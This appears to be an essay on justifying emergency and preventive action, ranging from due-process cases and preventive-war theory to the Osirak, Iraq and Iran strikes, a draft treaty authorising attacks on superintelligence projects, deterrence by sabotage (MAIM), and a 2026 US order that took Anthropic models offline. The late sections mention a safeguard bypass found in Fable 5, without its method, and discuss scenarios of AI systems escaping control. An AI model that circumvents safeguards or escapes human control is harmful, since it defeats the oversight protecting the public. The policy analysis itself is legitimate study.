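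The US Supreme Court ruled for the city in *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). Because rotten food is dangerous as long as somebody might sell it, the city could destroy it before giving the owner a hearing. If the owner sued, the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court. The people who had destroyed the poultry would have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat, or pay damages. Murray had put Geary in much the same position half a century earlier.

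The company replied that frozen poultry could wait safely in the warehouse until a hearing. The Court left the choice between storing and destroying it to the legislature. The company seems right that immediate destruction was unnecessary, because locking up the poultry would have protected customers just as well. Destroying the barrels would also destroy the main evidence in the later trial, so a sensible ordinance would at least require inspectors to keep a sample.

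*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set the standard American test, in which a court weighs three factors to decide how much procedure the government must provide before it takes something away. Officials had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that he should have had a hearing first. Alexander and Simon propose the same test for deciding when the state could switch off an AI system that the law counted as a person.

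- The private interest at stake is whatever the person stands to lose.
- The risk of error is the chance that the existing procedure will reach the wrong result, together with how far an extra safeguard would reduce that chance.
- The government's interest covers both the public purpose of acting and the cost of the extra procedure.

Suppose health inspectors want to close a dairy because they think its milk is making children ill. They are right in 80% of such cases. Closure costs the dairy $20,000 a day, and contaminated milk would do $30,000 of harm a day. A hearing takes three days to arrange, and we assume for simplicity that it always reaches the correct result.

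If the inspectors close the dairy at once and hold the hearing afterwards, there is a 20% chance that a harmless dairy loses three days' business, an expected loss of $12,000. If they wait for the hearing, there is an 80% chance that contaminated milk stays on sale for three days, an expected harm of $72,000. They should therefore close it first, unless contaminated milk would do less than $5,000 of harm a day.

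The inspectors must still take some precautions. If testing a second sample takes two hours and would clear half of the harmless dairies, the test saves an expected $6,000 of needless closure, while the delay costs only about $2,000. They ought to do the test before they close the dairy. The three factors thus help to decide which safeguards fit into the time available, which is a more useful question than whether there must be a full hearing.

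The figures are much harder to find in real cases. In Eldridge's, the reversal rate was about 3% if one counted every termination and nearly 60% if one counted only those appealed to a late stage. The Supreme Court decided that he could wait for his hearing because written medical evidence is fairly reliable and he would get the money back if he won. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the bank had already foreclosed on the family's home, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Repaying the benefits later would not have undone that. The test also leaves out Waldron's point that people have an interest in being heard even when a hearing would not change the result.

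### Reviewing a killing

Unlike the closing of a dairy, a killing cannot be reversed after a hearing. The Israeli Supreme Court faced this problem in December 2006, when it ruled on the army's practice of killing suspected terrorists in the West Bank and Gaza. It declined to rule that such killings were always lawful or always unlawful. Members of the armed groups were civilians, it held, and a civilian loses protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in the fighting. Planning attacks or sending others to carry them out counts as taking a direct part, but giving the group money does not. The court then set four conditions.

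- The army must have strong and convincing information about the target's identity and activities, and in case of doubt it must verify it carefully.
- It may not kill someone if a less harmful measure, such as arrest, would do without too much risk to soldiers' lives.
- An independent body must investigate thoroughly after each attack, and in suitable cases the state should compensate innocent civilians.
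- The expected harm to civilians nearby must be proportionate to the military advantage.

Three of these conditions, on evidence, necessity and proportionality, are familiar. The duty to investigate every attack is the most distinctive. The US Justice Department included no similar duty in its 2011 white paper, where it argued that no court was a suitable place to judge such operations.

The usefulness of a review depends on the quality of the investigation, as one attack shows. In July 2002, an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza to kill Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander. The bomb also killed his assistant and 13 civilians, most of them women and children. The government did not appoint a commission of inquiry until 2008, after a petition to the Supreme Court, and the commission reported in 2011. It found that the harm to civilians was disproportionate and blamed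 faulty intelligence, but it recommended no prosecutions. By then the officers involved had long since moved to other posts, and many more strikes had taken place without the benefit of its findings.

The European Court of Human Rights considered a different kind of mistake in *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988, British intelligence learned that three members of the Irish Republican Army planned to explode a car bomb in Gibraltar. The authorities let them cross the border. One of them parked a car, and a soldier looking from outside reported a suspicious aerial. Commanders told the soldiers following the three on foot that the car held a bomb that any of the suspects could set off by pressing a button. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers shot all three dead. The suspects had no weapons or detonators, and there was no bomb in the car. Police found the explosives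 two days later in another car, in Spain.

The court agreed unanimously that the soldiers had not violated the right to life, because they had honestly believed, for good reason, that they had to fire. By ten votes to nine, it held that the United Kingdom had violated that right in how it planned the operation. The authorities could have arrested the suspects at the border. They had not allowed for the chance that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed on guesses to the soldiers as certainties. They had also sent soldiers trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead.

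If the court had examined only the last few seconds, it would have found that the soldiers acted reasonably and stopped there. But their commanders had partly caused the emergency by passing up earlier chances to use milder measures, which left the soldiers almost no choice. An intervener should not get credit for acting at the last moment if its own carelessness is the reason it did not act earlier.

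The nine dissenting judges thought the majority was judging with hindsight. Arresting the three suspects at the border might have left too little evidence to convict them, and they could have tried again. That risk was real, and commanders have to take some risks either way. The majority answered that letting the three in exposed the people of Gibraltar to a greater risk, if they were as dangerous as the authorities believed.

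### What a serious review needs

Review can lower the threshold probability at which emergency action is justified. In the earlier case, acting would avert half of a feared harm of 1,000 units. Suppose the action is a suspension that harms the target by 1 unit a day and will last 200 days unless somebody ends it. Without review, a harmless target loses 200 units, and the threshold is 200 / (200 + 500 − 200), or 40%. If a review after ten days reliably releases harmless targets, they lose only 10 units, and the threshold falls to 10 / (10 + 500 − 200), or about 3%. If the reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, a harmless target loses 105 units on average, and the threshold is about 26%.

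A prompt and competent review therefore makes it reasonable to act on much weaker evidence, while a poor one hardly helps. An official who acts on weak evidence because a review will follow usually doesn't control that review, so the law has to guarantee that it is prompt and competent.

The reviewers must be independent of the intervener, because people are often reluctant to find that their colleagues did wrong. The inspector general who found nothing unlawful in the Kabul drone strike worked for the US Air Force, and the same finding from an outsider would have been easier to trust. The intervener must also be unable to choose the reviewers after the event or dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

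Reviewers also need the evidence, including whatever the intervener would rather keep secret. British courts have tried to handle secret evidence with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the material and argue for the detainee. After seeing it, they generally may not discuss it with him, so they struggle to find out whether he has an innocent explanation. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must at least learn enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. Where the target is an AI system, the company that built it will often hold the best evidence. Perez would give supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see it.

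Officials who act in an emergency also have to preserve the evidence. Chicago's inspectors could have kept a sample of the frozen chicken, and a ministry that disconnects an AI agent should save the agent's activity records from the hours before it acted. Without such evidence, a review can establish that the official was worried, but not whether the worry was justified.

The measure should end automatically if no review has taken place by a set deadline. Requiring the target to apply for a review is a much weaker safeguard, because a detainee may have no lawyer and a small company may run out of money before its case is heard. The deadline should be short enough that winning the review still helps the target. In the dairy example, a mistaken closure of 60 days would cost $1.2 million, and many dairies would go bankrupt before then.

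The intervener should carry the burden of proof, because it chose to act before anyone had heard the other side and normally knows its own reasons best. The US Supreme Court departed from this in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen whom the military held as an enemy combatant after his capture in Afghanistan. Four of the justices applied the *Mathews* factors and concluded that he was entitled to notice of the facts against him and a fair chance to rebut them before a neutral decision-maker. The military owed him this only once it decided to keep holding him, not on the battlefield. But the four also said that the hearing could begin with a presumption in favour of the government's evidence. After two years in a cell, a prisoner would struggle to overcome that presumption by proving where he had been in Afghanistan.

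The standard of proof should also rise with time. On the first night, reasonable suspicion may be all that anyone can have. A month later the intervener has had time to investigate, and if it still has only a suspicion, that is some evidence that the target is harmless. Since *Addington v. Texas* (1979), American law has required clear and convincing evidence before a state can commit a mentally ill person to hospital indefinitely.

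Finally, the reviewers should have the power to lift the measure, order compensation and refer an abuse for prosecution. The lawsuit that the Supreme Court promised the owner of the poultry in 1908 would be harder to win now against an individual official. Since the 1980s, American officials have generally been immune from damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. That immunity has some merit, since a health officer shouldn't hesitate to act for fear of losing her house. But the state should then pay in her place, because otherwise neither she nor the owner would have any reason to think that the mistake mattered.

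### When nobody can undo the act

A review can do less once the target is dead or an intervener has destroyed the only copy of something. It can still establish what happened, punish people who behaved badly, compensate the survivors and change the procedure. In *McCann*, the families received their legal costs but no damages, because the three people killed had been planning to plant a bomb. The families mainly won an official finding that the state had been in the wrong.

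Someone has to speak for a target that cannot speak for itself. When soldiers kill someone, the family's lawyers can question them at the inquest. Alexander and Simon suggest something similar for a suspended AI system with legal rights, which would be unconscious during its own hearing. The system would name an agent in advance, a human or another AI system, to argue for its release. This agent could still win something for the system itself, because it could run again, while lawyers at an inquest can only help people other than the one who died.

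Most of the safeguards on irreversible measures therefore have to come before the act. There is often time for a telephone call even when a hearing would take too long. American police can sometimes get a warrant from a judge by telephone in under an hour, and the analysts who followed the white Corolla in Kabul had eight hours. An officer with no part in the operation could have spent a few minutes of that time arguing that the driver was harmless. When there are only seconds, as there were for the soldiers in Gibraltar, the safeguards have to be in the planning, training and orders.

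Later review is still worth having in these cases, but it should not lower the evidence required the way it does for a suspension. If the measure in the earlier example were destruction, a harmless target would lose the full 200 units, and the threshold would stay at 40% however quickly the reviewers met, because they could not release a target that had already been destroyed.

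## Force by one state against another's dangerous project

Later review works when a court can make an intervener hand over its evidence and compensate for its mistakes. A state that bombs another state's reactor or laboratory seldom faces such a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. The Security Council can authorise force, but any permanent member can veto the resolution.

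A state that fears its neighbour may have no authority to turn to for protection. McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* describes a man in the same position. In about a week, an illness will begin to paralyse him temporarily, and an old enemy has threatened to kill him while he is paralysed. The man finds the plan in the enemy's diary and goes to the police, but the enemy, a former psychiatrist, persuades them that the man is delusional. The man cannot hide, because only one hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks the man is permitted to kill the enemy now, and concludes that a preventive war could in principle be just, though very rarely.

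Acting early is also harder to justify for states than for individuals. Police who raid the wrong flat may get hurt, but bombing the wrong country may start a war that kills thousands of people who had no part in the decision. A state's enemies can also claim any right that it claims for itself. The George W. Bush administration defended its 2003 attack on Iraq mainly by saying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought aggressive wars and was making threats. McMahan reports that critics said all of this was also true of the United States. The administration could have replied that only unjust threats count, but people in most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the ones they pose are not.

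The United Nations Charter allows states to defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs", so some lawyers reject even pre-emptive force, which is used against an attack about to begin. Hardly any think the Charter permits preventive force, which is used against a danger that is still developing, unless the Security Council has approved it. In September 2002 the Bush administration announced that it would act against such dangers anyway, and said it was adapting the idea of imminence to enemies who strike without warning. McMahan agrees with Ferzan that this abandons the idea of imminence. The Justice Department treated imminence in much the same way in 2011.

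### Sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer looked for a position between the *Caroline* test and a general licence for preventive war. He would let a state strike first once it faces a "sufficient threat", which means that the other side clearly intends to injure it, that the other side is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. Boasts, insults and the weapons-buying of an ordinary arms race are not enough. Walzer thinks states may act sooner than individuals because states have no police to turn to.

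Walzer's main example is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. President Nasser then said that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not mean to start the fighting, so no attack was imminent. But Egypt could keep its regular soldiers at the border indefinitely, while Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. If Israel had sent them home, it would have been open to attack at any time.

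That is a good last-window argument, because anyone could see what was ending the chance to act. The condition about intention fits less well. If Nasser would have been content to keep the straits closed without a war, he intended to endanger Israel rather than attack it, and Walzer has to treat an intention to endanger as an intention to attack. A state that applied Walzer's test less carefully could treat almost any military exercise as a sufficient threat.

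### An exception for rogue states

In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban asks which rule would do the least harm if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a rule that lets a state attack whenever fighting now looks better than fighting later. It would allow wars between dozens of pairs of hostile neighbours and rely on guesses about leaders' future intentions, which the leaders themselves may not know. Dishonest governments would abuse such a rule, but Luban thinks it would be bad even for honest ones.

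A new rule allowing states to attack first would also create some of the danger it is meant to prevent. Suppose a state loses 100 units if it is attacked first and 80 if it attacks first, with part of the 80 coming from other countries' sanctions. The state should then attack first only if it is more than 80% sure its rival will attack. If the rule makes such attacks respectable and the sanctions disappear, the loss from attacking first might fall to 60 units and the threshold to 60%. Each government knows that its rival's threshold has fallen too, so each has more reason to expect an attack and to attack first.

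Luban still makes an exception for preventive war against rogue states, because Britain and France might have prevented the Second World War by attacking Hitler in the mid-1930s. He defines a rogue state as one with a militaristic government, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. An attack by such a state may be nearly certain even though nobody knows the date. Luban would therefore judge imminence by how likely an attack is, with a threshold of perhaps 80%, instead of by how soon it will come.

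He does not let a government reach that figure by adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10% a year, the chance of at least one within N years is 1 − 0.9^N, which exceeds 80% after 16 years. But a neighbour with a 10% chance of attacking in any year most likely has no plan to attack. The evidence has to be about what the neighbour's current government has done and is preparing to do, not what its successors might do.

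Only the state in danger may use Luban's exception, and only against an armed attack. Luban points out that if economic threats counted, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor, because the American navy could cut off Japan's raw materials. Confining the right to the likely victim reduces the number of states that can act, which helps against the unilateralist's curse. But it also gives the decision to the most frightened party, and a frightened government will usually find it easy to see a neighbor as a rogue state.

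### Four standards, and who is missing from them

Michael Doyle, an international relations scholar at Columbia University, thinks existing law is too strict and the Bush administration's policy was far too loose. He especially objects to the view, associated with Vice President Dick Cheney, that even a 1% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first. If every state adopted that policy, "every state will be preempting every other state's preventive strikes". Wachter's *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book* explains the four standards Doyle would use instead.

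- Lethality is the loss of life and property to expect if nobody removes the threat.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat will come about.
- Legitimacy requires that the response be proportionate, use the least force that will do, and follow discussion with other states.
- Legality is the degree to which the response complies with existing international law. A state should go to the Security Council first. If it then acts alone, it should set up a national commission to examine the facts and publish what it finds.

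Doyle thinks that the sanctions on apartheid South Africa, the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and American measures against al-Qaeda in 1998 met these standards, and that the invasion of Iraq did not. Sanctions and a quarantine are much milder than an invasion, so they are fairly easy cases. The 1998 measures are a more awkward example because they included a missile attack on a medicine factory in Sudan, and the American government never produced convincing evidence that the factory had made ingredients for chemical weapons.

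The Cato Institute's review of Doyle's book *Striking First* objects that he leaves out procedural and institutional criteria. The national commission only partly answers this objection, because the government whose war it judges would appoint it.

McMahan (2007), in *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, notes that the four standards also leave out whether the people the attack will kill are liable to be killed. He imagines a country whose leaders are secretly planning an unjust war for next year while its soldiers, unaware of the plan, train at their bases. If killing the leaders would not stop the war, the threatened state would have to attack the soldiers, who have so far done nothing to threaten anyone.

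The fact that these soldiers *will* attack is not enough to make them liable, because in a long war the same is true of teenagers who are still at school. McMahan suggests that the soldiers are liable because they chose to join an army, or chose not to resist conscription, and so committed themselves to obey whatever their leaders ordered, though they were very unlucky in their leaders. He admits that this solution is incomplete. It works better for volunteers than for conscripts, who may face prison or worse if they refuse, and it does not cover civilians at all. Most of the killing in a preventive war therefore needs a lesser-evil justification.

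### Evidence before and payment after

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a substitute for the missing court. A state that wants to act preventively would sign a contract with a varied group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council beforehand and agree to let an impartial body evaluate the results. If that body found that the state had misdescribed the danger or used disproportionate force, the state would face penalties. States that had opposed the action would also face penalties if the danger turned out to be real. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

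Requiring payment would make a selfish government take account of harm it would otherwise ignore. Suppose an invasion would do 50 units of harm to the invader, whether or not the danger is real, and 400 units to the people invaded. The attack the invader fears would do 1,000 units of harm, and invading would avert half of that. If the invader ignores the harm to the people invaded, then by the threshold formula it should invade once the danger is 10% likely. If it must pay 400 units whenever the danger proves imaginary, the threshold rises to 50%.

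A powerful state might refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it put the money in escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did with assets when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could prevent a permanent member from vetoing an unwelcome report by agreeing in advance to treat votes on the report as procedural, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

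A harder problem is that preventive force destroys some of the evidence about whether it was needed. After an invasion, inspectors can find out whether weapons existed, but nobody can observe whether the defeated government would have used them. Strong states also have little reason to sign such a contract when they can act without one, and none has done so. Banta (2018) still ranks Buchanan's and Doyle's work as the most sophisticated attempts to permit preventive war without permitting too much of it.

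### The Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French and Italian engineers were building near Baghdad. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq meant to use it to make atomic bombs. He also said that the reactor would soon contain nuclear fuel, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Begin thus identified the event after which Israel could no longer strike safely, which most governments do not do. Iraq's government resembled Luban's rogue state, since it was plainly hostile to Israel and had invaded Iran the year before.

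The Security Council condemned the attack 12 days later in *Security Council resolution 487* (1981), by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favour. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been inspecting Iraq's nuclear sites under its safeguards, a system for detecting whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Council called the attack a serious threat to that whole system. It said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

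Later evidence has weakened Israel's case. American documents made public in 2021 strongly suggest that the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger, according to *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (The Independent, 2021). The reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and its suppliers could have stopped delivering fuel if they had caught Iraq cheating. The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using sources available only after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq's interest in a bomb had been weak and erratic before the attack. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* (The National Interest) summarises her view of the programme in 1981 as basically drifting.

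Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the secret programme was very inefficient. Even so, Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a nuclear weapon ten years later, when the Gulf War interrupted the programme.

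Defenders of the attack can rightly reply that nobody knows what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor and another ten years, and the delay was worth something. But when a strike delays a project and also makes the target more determined, its overall effect gets worse over time. For example, a strike might reduce a government's chance of building a bomb from 5% a year to zero for two years, but then raise it to 15% a year because of the anger and fear it caused.

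| Years from now | Chance of a bomb without a strike | Chance of a bomb after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 23% | 39% |
| 10 | 40% | 73% |

On these figures the strike helps for nearly three years and does harm afterwards, unless somebody uses the interval to remove the government's reasons for wanting a bomb. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer also suspects that a strike can help or harm, depending on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is not worth it, while one that can already make its own nuclear fuel has the knowledge to rebuild and a new reason to do so. This is only a hypothesis, since she counts just three such limited attacks: on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War, on Osirak, and on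 a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 was a much larger act of prevention, and the central factual claim behind it was false. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) records that the occupiers found no active nuclear weapons programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The survey group the United States sent to look for them concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stocks in 1991.

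Milder means than invasion were available and working. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. Their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in March 2003 that the remaining work would take months rather than years. The American and British governments gave no good reason to believe the last chance to stop an Iraqi attack would pass before the inspectors finished. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the war and the years of fighting after it.

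The invasion fails Luban's test as well as Doyle's, although Luban counts Saddam Hussein's Iraq as a clear example of a rogue state. Any new Iraqi weapons would probably have threatened Iran or Israel, so only those states could have used his exception. The United States had a better argument if Iraq was about to give such weapons to terrorists, but it would have needed evidence of an actual plan. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, the invaders would have lost whatever they had put in escrow. In fact, no outside body penalized them.

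Supporters of the war sometimes cite Libya, which gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. The invasion may have helped persuade its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, though he had begun negotiating with Britain and the United States before it started. North Korea, which Bush had also named as part of an "axis of evil", tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. After NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, North Korea's government said he had been foolish to disarm.

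### Iran in 2025

In 2011, Iran could already enrich uranium but did not seem to have decided to build a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer warned that an attack might lead it to build one sooner. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June, American aircraft dropped very large bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site near Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar. The fighting stopped on 24 June. It had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, by the Iranian government's count, and about 30 in Israel.

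Parts of the danger were easier to see than in Iraq, and the attackers knew fairly well what Iran could do. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far beyond what ordinary power stations need and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The attackers knew much less about what Iran had decided to do, and American intelligence agencies had said in March that it was not building a nuclear weapon.

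President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, and in July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Satellite pictures can show wrecked enrichment plants, but not a stock of uranium that fits into a few dozen containers. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July, and by November the agency still could not say where the uranium was.

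Soon after the attack on Iran began, Fields compared it with Osirak in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. It is too early to say that Iran will follow the same course. The strikes did real damage, and Iran's retaliation was smaller than many people had feared. But the strikes also ended most of the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was making a bomb, so the next government to consider a strike had to rely more on guesswork. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, on a much larger scale, they evidently did not believe that the first strikes had ended the danger.

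### A treaty that would permit attacks on AI projects

Some researchers think governments should be ready to use force against a project to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects such a system to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states would join.

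The draft treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some models available in 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit. The treaty would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, and would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings.

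Article XII of the draft treaty allows a member to take "protective actions" on credible evidence that a state or any other actor, whether or not it has joined the treaty, is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on computing hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must follow milder steps such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The intervener must limit harm to civilians where practicable and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must publicly state what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must stop once the threat has gone. Other members agree not to retaliate.

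The threat is explicit so that nobody has to carry it out. A government has a strong reason not to start the project if it knows exactly what will provoke an attack. If it has to guess, it might gamble that its rivals will only complain. Stating the limits publicly also makes a state less likely to mistake a raid on a data centre for the start of a general war.

These conditions are stricter than those of most preventive doctrines, but unlike Walzer's and Luban's, they don't require the target to intend harm. A state building superintelligence may be a peaceful democracy that hopes to cure cancer and has badly misjudged the risk. Luban rejects preventive war against unintended dangers, partly because it would make a state that emits a lot of greenhouse gas a lawful target. Scher and colleagues can appeal instead to McMahan's account, on which knowingly taking an unjust risk with other people's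 lives is enough to make someone liable. That would cover the leaders and senior researchers, but not the data centre's cleaners or the patients of a hospital that shares its electricity supply.

The chance of detecting a dangerous project depends largely on how many chips it needs. If an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small laboratory could not quickly break the upper limit. A thousand would need less than 12 days. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, which is little for a government, and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Scher and colleagues would look for chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections. These methods should work reasonably well against a project that needs tens of thousands of chips. They would work less well against better algorithms,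 which cannot be detected from electricity use. Scher and colleagues accept that technical progress could make the agreement less effective.

Bombing a data centre would stop a training run that depends on it. It would not remove the researchers' knowledge or, if the dangerous model already exists, copies of the weights stored elsewhere. A strike is therefore most useful early, when the evidence is weakest. A strike under the treaty would have a more lasting effect than a lone strike because treaty members would also control the supply of new chips, so the target would find it much harder to rebuild than Iraq did.

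The risk of escalation depends mainly on the target. A coalition led by the United States and China could probably disable a small country's data centre without starting a world war. If China were the suspect, the coalition would have split and the promise not to retaliate would be worth very little. Suppose an attack on a nuclear power has a 2% chance of causing a war as bad as the disaster it is meant to prevent. By the earlier formula, the danger must be more than 4% likely if the attack would avert half of it, and more than 20% likely if the attack would only delay the project and avert a tenth. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. That figure and Christiano's estimate both cover all future AI, so neither measures the risk from one data centre.

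The Executive Council governing the treaty would begin with only the United States and China as members, and they are also the states most likely to carry out an attack. If they destroyed a small state's data centre by mistake, that state would want somebody else to review the attack. Money set aside in advance, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest, would give it some chance of compensation.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

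*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that threats of this kind already restrain governments without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could still destroy it in return.

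1. If a state races to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every other state is in danger.
2. If the state succeeds and keeps control, it may be able to dominate every other state.
3. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.
4. They can do so fairly easily, by secretly corrupting training runs, hacking the data centre or, at worst, bombing it.
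5. Knowing this, no state will dare to make an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as a description of how powerful states will behave, not as a recommendation to attack. To make the situation safer, they want governments to agree on which steps would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what is happening inside those centres.

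Calling it a description does not settle whether an attack would be justified. Deterrence works only if the other side believes somebody would carry out the threat, so officials have to decide beforehand whether they would. Their two reasons for attacking are also very different morally. A system that escapes control would kill people who had no say in building it. A rival that merely becomes stronger has not yet injured anyone, and Walzer explicitly says that a growth in power is not a sufficient threat.

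Hendrycks and colleagues mention two nuclear precedents. In the 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with a preventive nuclear attack, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, both countries got the bomb, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This doesn't prove that waiting was safe, because the world was sometimes lucky. But an attack would almost certainly have been a terrible mistake, even though serious people thought at the time that the chance to act was running out.

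Several critics doubt that the comparison with mutual assured destruction holds. A state retaliates under that arrangement after seeing missiles in the air, but under MAIM it has to attack first, based on its judgment of a rival's research. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments would have to judge a rival's progress from indirect signs such as chips and data centres, and could miss a real breakthrough or imagine one. David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line a state must not cross has to be clearer and come earlier than the one Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. If governments wait until AI systems are rapidly improving one another, they may have only weeks to notice and respond.

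Hendrycks and colleagues are probably too optimistic about how easy sabotage would be. If a state expects sabotage, it will keep copies of its work, spread its computers over many sites and put the most important ones underground, as Iran did with its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow. Hidden projects are harder to inspect, so rivals will have less evidence just when they are most afraid. Secret sabotage carries less risk of war than bombing, but the target may mistake it for an ordinary fault and so not be deterred.

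Opening data centres to inspection by rivals would help most, because it would give a worried government an alternative to attacking. Suppose American officials think there is a 5% chance that a Chinese data centre is training a forbidden system. Asking to inspect it would carry little risk and might settle the matter in days. If China refused, the probability would rise, but it would stay far from certainty, since a government with only ordinary military secrets in the building would refuse as well.

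## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

A government worried about a company on its own territory has an easier task than one worried about a foreign data centre. It can demand records, talk to the engineers the same day and, if the law allows, order a model switched off by letter. The United States did this to Anthropic in June 2026.

### From release to restoration

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave access only to selected organisations so they could strengthen their own defences. On 9 June it released two successors that shared one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a few of these organisations, while Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier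 the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which they did not describe.

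At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 pm Fable 5 was offline, but Anthropic's older models kept running.

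On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

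### Two accounts of the bypass

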